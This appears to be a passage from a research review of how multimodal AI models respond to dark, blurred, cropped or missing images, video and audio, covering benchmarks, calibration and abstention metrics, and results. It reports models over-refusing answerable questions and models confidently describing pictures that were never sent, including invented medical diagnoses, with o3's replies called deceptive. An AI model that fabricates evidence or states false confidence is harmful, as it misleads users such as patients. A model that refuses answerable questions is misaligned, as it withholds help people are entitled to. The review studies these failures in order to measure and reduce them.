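| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.0 |

On answerable questions alone, LLaVA-Video beats Qwen2.5-VL by 11 points, and GPT-5-chat beats GPT-4o by 16. When the score also counts refusals, Qwen2.5-VL beats LLaVA-Video and GPT-4o beats GPT-5-chat. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is more useful for understanding scoring than for judging today's chatbots.

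The last column has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Judging from the scores, about 38 percent of the questions were unanswerable at 64 frames but only 22 percent at 256. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 55.4 to 49.8 between these two levels. With the 64-frame mix, it would have scored 55.9 at 256 frames, so the changing mix accounts for the whole fall. Yu and colleagues read the general decline in scores as a sign that models struggle with long inputs, but a tester can judge that only from the separate columns.

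The standard VirtueBench prompt tells models not to guess. When Yu and colleagues removed that instruction, refusals on unanswerable questions fell by nearly half for most of the models that had been good at refusing. Users rarely add such an instruction, so a test should include a run without it.

One VirtueBench question is about the grandsons of Gucci's founder. With 64 frames, the family tree on screen is incomplete, yet GPT-5 gave the right number, probably from general knowledge. The test counts this as an error because the prompt restricts the answer to the frames, though the reply would have helped someone who just wanted to know. The rule makes more sense for questions about events in the video itself, which a model can't answer from general knowledge.

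At 1,024 frames the tree was complete, but Qwen3-VL-32B still refused to answer. VirtueBench's scores don't separate this kind of over-refusal from wrong answers, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score of 30 percent on answerable questions could reflect poor vision, excessive caution or both.

### Who decides that the evidence is insufficient

A test of stated confidence needs only the right answers, as with the food photos, but a test of abstention also needs a label for whether the evidence is sufficient. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which an item is answerable if the evidence contains enough unambiguous information to determine the answer, and unanswerable if the required information is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or out of scope.

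A simulator can supply this label by construction, but with real recordings people have to assign it. For VirtueBench, one annotator labelled each version of a video, a second checked the labels, and the team discarded disputed questions. The annotators had access to the original answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, which saves time but could lead an annotator to "find" evidence that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 60 questions independently, and the two agreed on 57. Independent labels are better evidence, because a checker who sees the first label may just accept it. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) also had people judge each item separately in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, which covers inputs that contradict each other.

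Each question's label should reflect the input the model received. Qwen2-Audio processes only 30 seconds of sound, so Nesterenko and colleagues cut every recording in their main test to 30 seconds and kept an answerable question only if the shortened recording contained the answer. Otherwise, they would have counted justified abstentions as over-refusals.

Zhang and colleagues used three labels for questions, because two would leave no place for the jar on which only the first few letters are legible. A question is "answerable" if the video shows the answer and "unanswerable" if nothing visible bears on it. It is "guessable" if the answer is out of sight but a visible clue, which another viewer could verify, narrows it to a few candidates. In one guessable example, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. The video doesn't show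 the next step, but the finished part is a strong hint. The right reply to a guessable question is a guess with a hedge such as "probably". The test has 661 answerable, 429 guessable and 631 unanswerable questions.

### Multiple choice or free replies

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and testers can measure abstention by adding an option such as "cannot be determined". But listing the options also helps the model. Al Nazi and colleagues gave five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and abstention. When they removed the options for two Qwen3-Omni models, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on inputs where the video, sound and text agreed, and by more than 60 points where two of the three showed something else.

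Some multiple-choice tests also make questions unanswerable in ways that have little to do with weak evidence. *AQUA-Bench* (2026), an audio test, uses three methods that also appear in MM-UPD: removing the right option, supplying options that don't fit the question, and asking a question that doesn't fit the recording. With the first two methods, the recording can be clear, and a model passes by rejecting a bad list of options. That skill is useful, but it is different from noticing that a voice is too faint.

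Free replies are closer to how people use chatbots, but the tester needs a rule for scoring hedges. Suppose a model replies "I'm not sure, but it looks like cumin" about a label it can't read. Pramono and colleagues count this as an answer, and therefore a failure. Nesterenko and colleagues put hedges in a separate category. Zhang and colleagues count it as a guess, which is right if a visible clue supports cumin and wrong if nothing does. Abstention rates from different tests are therefore comparable only if the tests score hedges the same way.

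Zhang and colleagues also score the type of reply separately from its content. The separate scores show whether a model needs better perception because it missed the clue, or better wording because it used the clue correctly but stated the result as fact.

### Checking that the recording matters

If a model can answer from the question alone, darkening the picture doesn't make the question harder, and a confident reply isn't a sign of overconfidence. *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checked for such questions in WorldSense, an existing test of video with sound. Models answered 14.4 percent of its questions correctly from the question and options alone, 14.2 percent from the sound alone and 15.7 percent from the picture alone. The exact shares depend on the models tested.

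A tester can filter such questions out. Yu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a single random frame from each video and discarded every question it could answer. Zhang and colleagues kept their questions and reran all ten models without the video. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 83–98 percent to 24–42 percent, so the video clearly mattered. On guessable questions, the rate at which models reached the answer that the clue supports fell less, from 77 percent with the video to 48 percent without it. Much of what looks like a guess from visual clues may therefore be common sense.

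Hu and colleagues also built a test that requires the model to mark when the evidence occurs. Their stricter score gives 0 for a wrong answer. For a right answer, it gives the overlap between the marked and true time spans, using the lower of the overlaps for sound and picture. Overlap is the time both spans share divided by the total time they cover. If the evidence runs from second 10 to 14 and the model marks 12 to 16, they share 2 of 6 seconds, so the overlap is 0.33. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 79.4 percent of the questions correctly but scored 35.1 percent on this measure, compared with 94.3 percent for human experts. Imprecise timestamps explain part of this gap, so lucky guesses don't account for all of it.

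The wording of an unanswerable question can also reveal that it has no answer. Nesterenko and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on synthetic speech and told it that it could abstain. It wrongly answered 17.5 percent of the unanswerable questions written by a language model, but 78.6 percent of those that crowdworkers had written to look answerable. A tester who relies on generated questions may therefore greatly underestimate how often a model makes things up.

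### Scoring confidence

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers by confidence into groups, often ten:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The Brier score uses individual answers without grouping them. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

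AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about clear pictures, states 90 percent confidence every time and gets 90 right. The tester then darkens the pictures, and the chatbot still states 90 percent confidence but gets only 22 right.

| Pictures | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
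|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 of 100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Dark | 22 of 100 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

On the clear pictures, the chatbot is like the one that gave every jar label 70 percent. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence can't show which answers are wrong. On the dark pictures, ECE is above 0 because the chatbot is overconfident, while AUROC stays at 0.5 because every pair is still tied.

The results on Ferdous's darkest photos are close to the second row. Qwen2-VL-2B got 22 percent right, stated 87 percent confidence on average and had an ECE of 0.65. Its stated confidence was far too high, but its AUROC of 0.68 means that confidence still helped a little in picking out mistakes.

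The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. Always stating 90 percent on the clear pictures gives 0.09, which looks good. Another model might get half of its answers right, stating 65 percent for every right answer and 35 percent for every wrong one. Its score would be worse, about 0.12, even though its stated confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones.

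Pooling results across different levels of damage can hide miscalibration. Suppose the chatbot states 56 percent confidence for all 200 pictures. Its overall accuracy is (90 + 22) / 200, or 56 percent, so the pooled ECE is 0. Yet it is underconfident by 34 points on the clear pictures and overconfident by 34 points on the dark ones.

AUROC can also mislead when it is pooled across levels of damage. If the chatbot states 90 percent for every clear picture and 50 percent for every dark one, its pooled AUROC is about 0.84, though it is still 0.5 at each level. The pooled figure reflects something useful, because the chatbot is less confident about dark pictures. But within either group, the user still can't tell which answers to check. Nesterenko and colleagues also avoid pooling when they predict errors from a model's internal state. They evaluate their method on unanswerable questions alone,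 because otherwise it could score well just by recognising the type of question. Testers should therefore report calibration and discrimination together, and separately for each level of damage.

The risk-coverage curve turns confidence into a practical choice. The tester ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the top share (the coverage) and computes the error rate among those (the risk):

risk = wrong answers kept / all answers kept.

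Suppose a chatbot reads ten labels and its three mistakes rank sixth, ninth and tenth in confidence. If it keeps only its five most confident answers, none is wrong. If it keeps eight, one is wrong, a risk of 12.5 percent, and if it keeps all ten, the risk is 30 percent. The average risk over the ten possible cut-offs is about 10 percent, while a random ranking would average 30 percent. Researchers often report this average, or a close variant, as the area under the curve.

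The curve depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't show whether the confidence figures are accurate. If all answers have the same confidence, they can't be ranked. A cut-off that works on good input can also fail on bad input. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87 and 90 percent in every condition Ferdous tested. A developer who chose a cut-off of 80 percent using clear photos would probably let through most answers about the darkest photos, where 78 percent of answers were wrong.

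### Scoring abstention

Two rates describe when a model abstains:

correct abstention rate = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

over-refusal rate = abstentions on answerable questions / all answerable questions.

As LLaVA's results on VisionTrap showed, neither rate means much alone. Accuracy also needs a clear denominator. If a model abstains on 40 of 100 answerable questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right, its accuracy is 90 percent on the questions it answered but 54 percent on all 100. Nesterenko and colleagues divide by all the answerable questions, so a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard ones.

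Pramono and colleagues combine these measures into the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate).

The false abstention rate is the over-refusal rate. Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 72 percent, a correct abstention rate of 18 percent and a false abstention rate of 0.7 percent. This gives 0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007), or about 0.125. (The published score is 0.126, because Pramono and colleagues calculated it for each of four sets of questions and then averaged.)

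A model that always abstains has an accuracy of 0, so its PECS is 0. A model that never abstains also scores 0, even if it answers every answerable question correctly, because there is no difference between its abstention rates on the two kinds of question. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, because its two rates are about equal.

Subtracting false abstentions can lower a model's score substantially. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on 29 percent of the answerable questions in one set. Its accuracy multiplied by its correct abstention rate was 0.328, but its PECS was 0.208.

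PECS still leaves out a lot. A model with 25 percent accuracy and a 50-point difference between its abstention rates would also score 0.125, despite having different faults from GPT-5 Pro. A false abstention usually lowers the score twice, by reducing both accuracy and the difference. And because a hedged answer counts as an answer, a model that learned to say "probably" when appropriate would not score any higher.

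For tests with guessable questions, Zhang and colleagues measure how much the type of reply reveals about the evidence:

evidence sensitivity = 100 × I(L; R) / H(L).

L is the label (answerable, guessable or unanswerable) and R is the type of reply (answer, guess or refusal). H(L) is the entropy of the labels, and I(L; R) is the part of that entropy removed by knowing the type of reply. The score is 0 if the model replies in the same way to everything and 100 if the type of reply always identifies the label. On this test, a model that only answers or refuses can score at most 61.6, so a higher score requires hedged guesses. GPT-6.1 Terra scored highest of the ten models, with 44.9 when the prompt offered all three types of reply. But the measure ignores which reply goes with which label. A model that refused every answerable question, answered every unanswerable one and guessed on the rest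 would score 100, so the ordinary rates have to be reported with it.

### A checklist before trusting the scores

- Sample size: Small groups produce calibration errors by chance. With ten answers at 90 percent confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.07. For AUROC, the number of wrong answers matters as much as the total, and with no wrong answers it is undefined.
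- Confidence intervals: A correct abstention rate of 18 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 27 percent with 100 questions, and 16 to 21 percent with 1,000 (using Wilson's method, which suits proportions). Several questions about one video are not independent, so Zhang and colleagues resampled whole videos when they computed intervals for their training results. For matched pairs, McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose two results differ. Even a narrow interval can mislead. On Ferdous's clean photos, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.49, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.51. But an accuracy of 99 percent on 100 photos means that a single mistake decided the result, and resampling the same photos can't show how another mistake would have ranked.
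- Unparseable replies: Report how many there were and what happened to them. If 20 of 100 replies are unreadable and 60 of the rest are right, accuracy is 75 percent without the unreadable replies and 60 percent if they count as failures. Zhang and colleagues excluded them in their main comparison, but they made up less than 2.5 percent in every condition. For the small model SmolVLM, Ferdous got a readable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts.
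- Validation of the judge model: Free replies usually need a language model to grade them, and people should check a sample of its grades. Nesterenko and colleagues compared seven candidate judges with 93 answers graded by hand, and the one they chose agreed on 95 percent. Agreement between several judge models is weaker evidence, because they may share the same mistakes. The check should also cover hedged replies separately. Pramono and colleagues had a judge model classify what was wrong with answers to unanswerable questions, and it matched human labels 93 percent of the time. Yet it missed 8 of the 13 replies in which the model admitted that it couldn't tell and then answered anyway.

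## What models say when images and video are weak

Most tested models sound about as sure when a picture is badly damaged as when it is good, even when their accuracy has fallen sharply. Many also describe a picture when none was sent. The tested models date mostly from 2023 to 2025, and the clearest progress among them is in handling missing pictures.

### Damaged photographs

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three commercial models (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) 78 questions about photographs. They damaged each photograph with random noise, blur or JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. Of the questions, 36 were easy, such as what a bench is made of, 29 were tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 required counting things, such as the birds in a large flock.

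For the easy and tricky questions, the models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent, mostly between 80 and 100. On the easy questions, average confidence was higher than accuracy for every model at every level of damage. On the tricky ones, the gap widened as the damage got worse. GPT-4 Vision, for example, correctly named the tag on a sheep's ear with 95 percent confidence. With some noise added to the image, it found nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95 percent confidence.

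Stated confidence sometimes fell. Claude 3 Opus recognised a photo of a bridge in Kyoto, but at the strongest blur it mistook the place for a lake in Italy, and its stated confidence fell to 60 percent. Across the whole test, though, confidence fell less than accuracy did.

The type of damage also affected how the models replied. They often recognised heavy blur as a fault and declined to answer. They were less likely to recognise noise, and sometimes mistook a noisy photo for a pointillist painting, made of small dots of colour. A noisy picture still has plenty of sharp but meaningless detail.

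Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-4 Vision refused far more of the blurred and tricky pictures than the other two models and had the lowest ECE, so Borszukovszki and colleagues concluded that refusing can improve calibration. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because a model that refuses the worst pictures is scored only on the rest. Its ECE can therefore fall even if its confidence numbers are no better. Users still benefit because they receive fewer wrong answers.

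The models were most overconfident on the counting questions. They had to give a range that they were 95 percent sure contained the true number, but in most conditions fewer than 25 percent of the ranges contained it. Their best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. The models almost never declined to answer, even when asked for the number of bamboo trees in a photo that didn't show the trunks. Out of 208 requests each, GPT-4 Vision refused nine, Gemini two and Claude none.

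With so few questions, a single mistake moves accuracy by about three percentage points, so small differences between these models mean little. The study also had no access to the models' token probabilities, so it couldn't show whether they were internally uncertain.

Ferdous was able to check this in July 2026 with small open models. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence had stayed close to 90 percent even on the darkest food photos. Ferdous also computed the model's internal confidence, which is the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones in conditions with enough mistakes for a useful comparison.

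| Photos | Mistakes per 100 answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strongest motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strongest loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, middle level | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, strongest level | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

While the model could still recognise most of the dishes, its internal confidence was a good guide to its mistakes, but its stated confidence was a poor one. The results for motion blur and resolution are better evidence of this than the result for clean photos, because each includes several mistakes and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Ferdous gives more prominence to the clean-photo result, which depends on a single mistake.

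In the darkest photos, neither measure did much to separate right answers from wrong ones. The low AUROC is partly unavoidable, because the model did no better there than by guessing, and no measure of confidence can pick out the right answers if they are right by luck. The more serious failure is that confidence stayed high. Accuracy fell by 77 points, but internal confidence fell by only about 6 and stated confidence by 3.

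SmolVLM, the other model, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 97 to 42 percent in the darkest photos, and the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.54. Ferdous couldn't compare its internal confidence with its stated confidence because SmolVLM rarely gave a number.

Temperature scaling, a standard repair for miscalibrated confidence, made the dark photos worse. It adjusts each confidence level p with a single constant T:

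ln(new p / (1 − new p)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T.

A T above 1 pulls confidence towards 50 percent, and a T below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 100. Ferdous fitted T on clean photos, where the model was slightly underconfident: its stated confidence was about 90 percent, but it was right 99 percent of the time. The best T was 0.50, which turns 90 percent into about 99 and cut ECE on clean photos from 0.090 to 0.002. But the same T turns 87 percent into about 98, which made the model more overconfident on the darkest photos and raised ECE there from 0.650 to 0.756.

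Ferdous tested one set of artificially damaged photos and used one confidence prompt per model. None of the four answer options let the models abstain, so the study can't show whether they would have declined to name a dish they couldn't see.

### Gaps that models notice and gaps they miss

*Knowing When Not to Answer*, from April 2026, gave models the chance to abstain on 2,079 questions about science diagrams and long documents. Changes to the evidence or the question had made 942 of these unanswerable. The changes included masking part of a diagram, darkening it, hiding a page and adding a caption that contradicts the document. In one condition the models were simply free to abstain, and in another the prompt warned them of consequences for wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

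| Model | Diagrams, no warning | Diagrams, warning | Documents, no warning | Documents, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 41.7 | 17.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 37.2 | 2.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 37.9 |

Without the warning, all three models answered nearly every unanswerable question about diagrams. The warning helped a lot and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by at most 6.5 points, but the models still made up answers to most of the unanswerable diagram questions.

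Asking for a confidence rating also revealed doubt that was missing from ordinary replies. When GPT-5 rated its answers about documents from 1 to 5 and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or lower as abstentions, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 2.0 to 58.6 percent, but this also led to an over-refusal rate of about 9 percent. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same test questions, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

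The paper concludes that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. This conclusion is based on a breakdown of results for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, when its prompt included the warning and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Material | Change | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Hidden pages or masked text | 86.4 |
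| Documents | Altered numbers or distorted tables | 71.4 |
| Documents | Question about a period the document doesn't cover | 64.8 |
| Documents | Contradictory captions or units | 37.6 |
| Diagrams | Question rewritten to need unavailable information | 78.5 |
| Diagrams | Several valid interpretations | 45.8 |
| Diagrams | Blur, darkness or covered areas | 43.3 |
| Diagrams | Masked or cropped parts | 26.2 |

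The document results fit that conclusion, but the diagram results don't. Claude abstained less often on masked or cropped diagrams, where evidence is removed outright, than on blurred or dark ones. The paper also gives a better explanation, which is that abstention depends on how plainly the input shows that something is missing. A hidden page leaves an obvious gap, while a cropped diagram still looks like a diagram. This suggests that when someone films a kitchen shelf, a chatbot is more likely to abstain if a jar faces the wall than if a thumb covers half of its label.

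The true abstention rates may be lower than these figures. The researchers used two vision models to screen the questions and discarded any that both answered, which favours questions with gaps that models can recognise. The screening models also came from the same families as the tested ones.

A masked diagram may also fail to raise doubt because the model's answer never depended much on the masked part. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested how common this is with six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Software found the object that a question was about and blurred only that area. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer before and after the blur:

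sensitivity = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q),

where p is a token's probability with the clear picture and q its probability with the blurred one. Suppose a model gives "yes" 95 percent and "no" 5 percent. If the blur lowers "yes" to 90 percent, the sensitivity is about 0.02, and if it lowers "yes" to 60 percent, it is about 0.33. Zhang treats anything below 0.05 as insensitive, which in this example allows a fall to about 85 percent.

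By this measure, the models were insensitive on 40 to 97 percent of questions, depending on the model and the test. This doesn't mean they ignored the pictures. When Zhang blurred the whole image, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive on only 6 percent of questions, compared with 42 percent when the blur covered just the relevant area. Blurring only part of the image can leave a model with no reason to change its answer. A blurred dog on a lawn still looks like a dog, and the leash next to it is another clue. The software may also have blurred the wrong place, which is most likely with charts and diagrams.

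The worrying cases are those where the model is also wrong and confident. On HallusionBench, a test with visual illusions and charts, such answers typically made up 25 to 30 percent of the least sensitive fifth. Zhang also shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly with internal confidence above 99 percent, even though blurring the relevant area changed almost nothing. Even a very strict confidence threshold would have let these mistakes through.

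Zhang then checked whether the blur registered inside the models. On 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier using the output of each model's image encoder could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model's preferred answer changed on only 2 to 11 percent of the same questions, so the encoder's output contained information about the blur that had little effect on the answer. Zhang sees this as a fault in how the model passes that information along. The comparison is suggestive, but detecting a blur is much easier than knowing whether it hides the answer.

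Low sensitivity is also an unreliable warning sign by itself. It identified Qwen2.5-VL-32B's wrong answers to science questions with an AUROC of 0.87, though on only 46 questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on maths questions, the AUROC was 0.29, so insensitive answers were more often right. Zhang compared signals on perception tasks across 18 combinations of model and test. Ordinary internal confidence was the best signal in 10 of them, and a mixture of signals was best in most of the others.

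### Fewer frames and the idea of warrant

Removing frames from a video can remove evidence even though each remaining frame looks fine. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.0 Flash became less confident when it received fewer frames. The test used 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a set of questions about short everyday videos. A third were about what is visible, a third about the order of events and a third about causes. The model received 15 to 18 frames in the normal condition and 6 in the sparse condition.

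With the normal number of frames, Gemini's stated confidence was useful for deciding which answers to keep. When Ortiz kept nearly every answer, 23.6 percent were wrong. A confidence threshold of 71 percent cut the error rate to 9.4 percent and left 63.7 percent of the questions answered. Gemini mostly gave round numbers, so this threshold in effect kept answers rated 90 percent or higher. A threshold of 92 percent cut the error rate to 1.9 percent but left only 52 answers.

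| Measure | 15–18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, no threshold | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Median stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Average stated confidence | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| Coverage at the 71 percent threshold | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Wrong answers at that threshold | 9.4% | 9.3% |

Removing two-thirds of the model's frames raised its error rate by only about 4 percentage points, so most questions evidently didn't need the extra frames. A well-calibrated model should have lowered its confidence by about the same amount, and this model's average confidence fell by about 3 points. The confidence threshold also rejected more answers and kept the error rate among the rest at about 9 percent. Ortiz emphasises that median confidence stayed at 90 percent and concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence. The other results support a milder conclusion, since the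 median stayed the same because so many answers had the same rating.

These averages hide signs of a real problem. On questions about what is visible, the threshold let through 81 percent of answers in both conditions, but the error rate among them rose from about 7 to 14 percent, a difference of only about five mistakes. In another test, Ortiz showed the model six frames from only the first or second half of each video and asked for just the letter of the answer. Accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower than with all the frames, while internal confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen letter, hardly changed. Both results suggest that confidence can stay too high when the model has less evidence, but they come from one older model and a small set of questions.

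To describe what confidence should do, Ortiz introduces the idea of warrant. The warrant of an answer is the highest confidence that the available evidence can support, or the chance of being right that an ideal reasoner would have with the same frames. Ortiz's proposed rule is

stated confidence ≤ warrant + a small tolerance.

Suppose a user films someone putting keys into one of two identical drawers, but the sampled frames show only the moments before and after, with both drawers closed. If nothing else favours either drawer, the evidence warrants only 50 percent confidence in "the left drawer". A model that gives this answer with 90 percent confidence is overconfident, even if the keys are there.

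Calibration can't catch this fault in a single answer because it compares averages over many answers. Warrant applies to individual answers and depends on the evidence the model received, so it should fall when the decisive frame is missing and stay the same when only redundant frames are missing.

The rule sets only an upper limit on stated confidence, so a model that always states zero confidence would satisfy it. It therefore needs to be combined with a test of over-refusal. Warrant is also hard to measure, and Ortiz doesn't estimate it or test a system that enforces the rule. People's accuracy with the same frames would give only a minimum, since an ideal reasoner might notice clues that people miss. In a simulated scene, a tester could continue the visible part many times and count the outcomes. For ordinary footage, a cruder substitute is labels like those in VirtueBench, which record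 whether the sampled frames contain the answer.

Ortiz also compressed the frames heavily as a control, which raised the error rate by only 0.6 points. This result and Ferdous's results with mild damage show that a picture can look much worse to a person but still be good enough for the model, in which case the model's confidence should not fall.

### Pictures that were never there

A simple way to test whether a model notices missing evidence is to ask about a picture without supplying one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, including a question about which fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. They gave the models only the question, as if a user had forgotten to attach the image. They counted a reply as a mirage if it described details of the absent picture without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the picture was missing.

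The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. Some replies contained specific licence plates or expiry dates. When Asadi and colleagues added instructions common in benchmark tests, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 percent. Chatbot developers often add instructions about reply format, so they should test how their product responds to missing images when using its own prompt.

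Medical mirages were often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive a confident warning about skin cancer.

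Accuracy scores don't reveal the problem, because models can often work out the answer from the question alone. On six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy without any images or video. GPT-5.1 answered 44 percent of a set of five-option microscopy questions correctly without the images and 61.5 percent with them. When the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Asadi and colleagues infer that models use hidden patterns in the questions when they behave as if they had an image, but not when told to guess, though they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Testers looking for questions that don't need the picture should still try both prompts, because the guessing prompt may miss some.

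A failed camera may send a black frame, and a software fault may send the wrong picture. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested both faults on ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They asked 1,000 questions with the right picture, a black one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. Before any extra training, the models answered as if they had the right picture in 45 percent (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 88 percent (Idefics3-8B) of the faulty cases.

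Qwen2.5-VL-7B had its highest mirage rate with black pictures, at 74 percent, compared with 38 percent for wrong pictures of the same kind and 24 percent for wrong pictures of a different kind. This order is surprising, since a black picture should be the easiest fault to spot. The scoring may partly explain it. A reply that correctly described a wrong picture didn't count as a mirage, even if it never mentioned the mismatch, whereas a black picture has no content to describe.

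The prompt again had a large effect. On a smaller set of questions, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 45 to 90 percent. Ahmed and colleagues warn that all of these rates are probably too high. Their judge, a language model given captions of the pictures, flagged nearly all the mirages that people had identified, but about 40 percent of the replies it flagged were false alarms.

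### How far newer models have moved

OpenAI reports the largest published improvement. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive replies to 87 percent of the questions, compared with 9 percent for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, describes these replies as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

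OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, including images, from some requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The result shows that a developer can greatly reduce this fault. It gives less reason to think that the model notices weak evidence in general, because the test closely resembles the training.

The other GPT-5 results suggest that the skill doesn't transfer easily. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, GPT-5 abstained on no more than 5 percent of unanswerable questions unless the prompt included a warning or a request for a confidence rating. Asadi and colleagues also found high mirage rates for GPT-5 and other models. They ran some of the GPT models with reasoning switched off and asked about many kinds of pictures, whereas OpenAI's 9 percent is for the reasoning version answering questions about charts. A developer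 who uses a faster version of a model may therefore see a different rate.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a related test by Anthropic. One set of 500 prompts refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders, and another 500 ask for tools that the model doesn't have. The summary reports a rate of 84.8 percent for replies without invented content. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's result because the test covers more than pictures.

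Larger models also do better, but not well enough to solve the problem. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL's mirage rate fell from 45 percent with 7 billion parameters to 39 percent with 32 billion and 28 percent with 72 billion.

Newer models still have trouble when a picture is present but lacks the answer. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash were given no instruction about abstaining, and they refused fewer questions about ordinary videos that lacked the answer than about blank videos. GPT-5 Pro answered most of the unanswerable questions in TRAPSBench.

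There is much less evidence for damaged pictures. Borszukovszki and colleagues, Ferdous and Ortiz all tested models released before 2026, and none of them repeated a test on successive versions of the same model, so their results can't show whether the strongest current models lower their stated confidence as a picture gets darker. A developer can find out by testing a model on a few hundred photos at graded levels of darkness, as long as some are dark enough to make the model fail.

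## What models say when sound is weak or missing

Like image models, audio models usually answer even when the recording doesn't settle the question. Some also reply that they received no recording when the user supplied one. Most of the models tested are small and open, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Questions without a right option

The multiple-choice test *AQUA-Bench*, from January 2026, uses short clips of animals, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs, plus questions from the existing audio test MMAU. Each ordinary question has three unanswerable versions. If the question is which animal is making the sound in a clip of a barking dog, the first version leaves "dog" out of the options. The second lists moods instead of animals. The third asks what colour the dog is. In each case, the right choice is "none of the above" or its equivalent.

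The table shows results for animal sounds. The "ordinary" column gives accuracy on questions that have an answer. The other columns show how often the model rejected an unanswerable version of the question. To exclude cases where the model misidentified the sound, these columns count only clips whose animal it had already named correctly.

| Model | Ordinary | Right option missing | Options don't fit | Question doesn't fit |
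|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4 | 20.5 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, told to reason first | 96.4 | 59.1 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, told to reason first | 77.5 | 31.9 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 55.3 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 86.1 | 51.0 | 86.1 | 80.0 |

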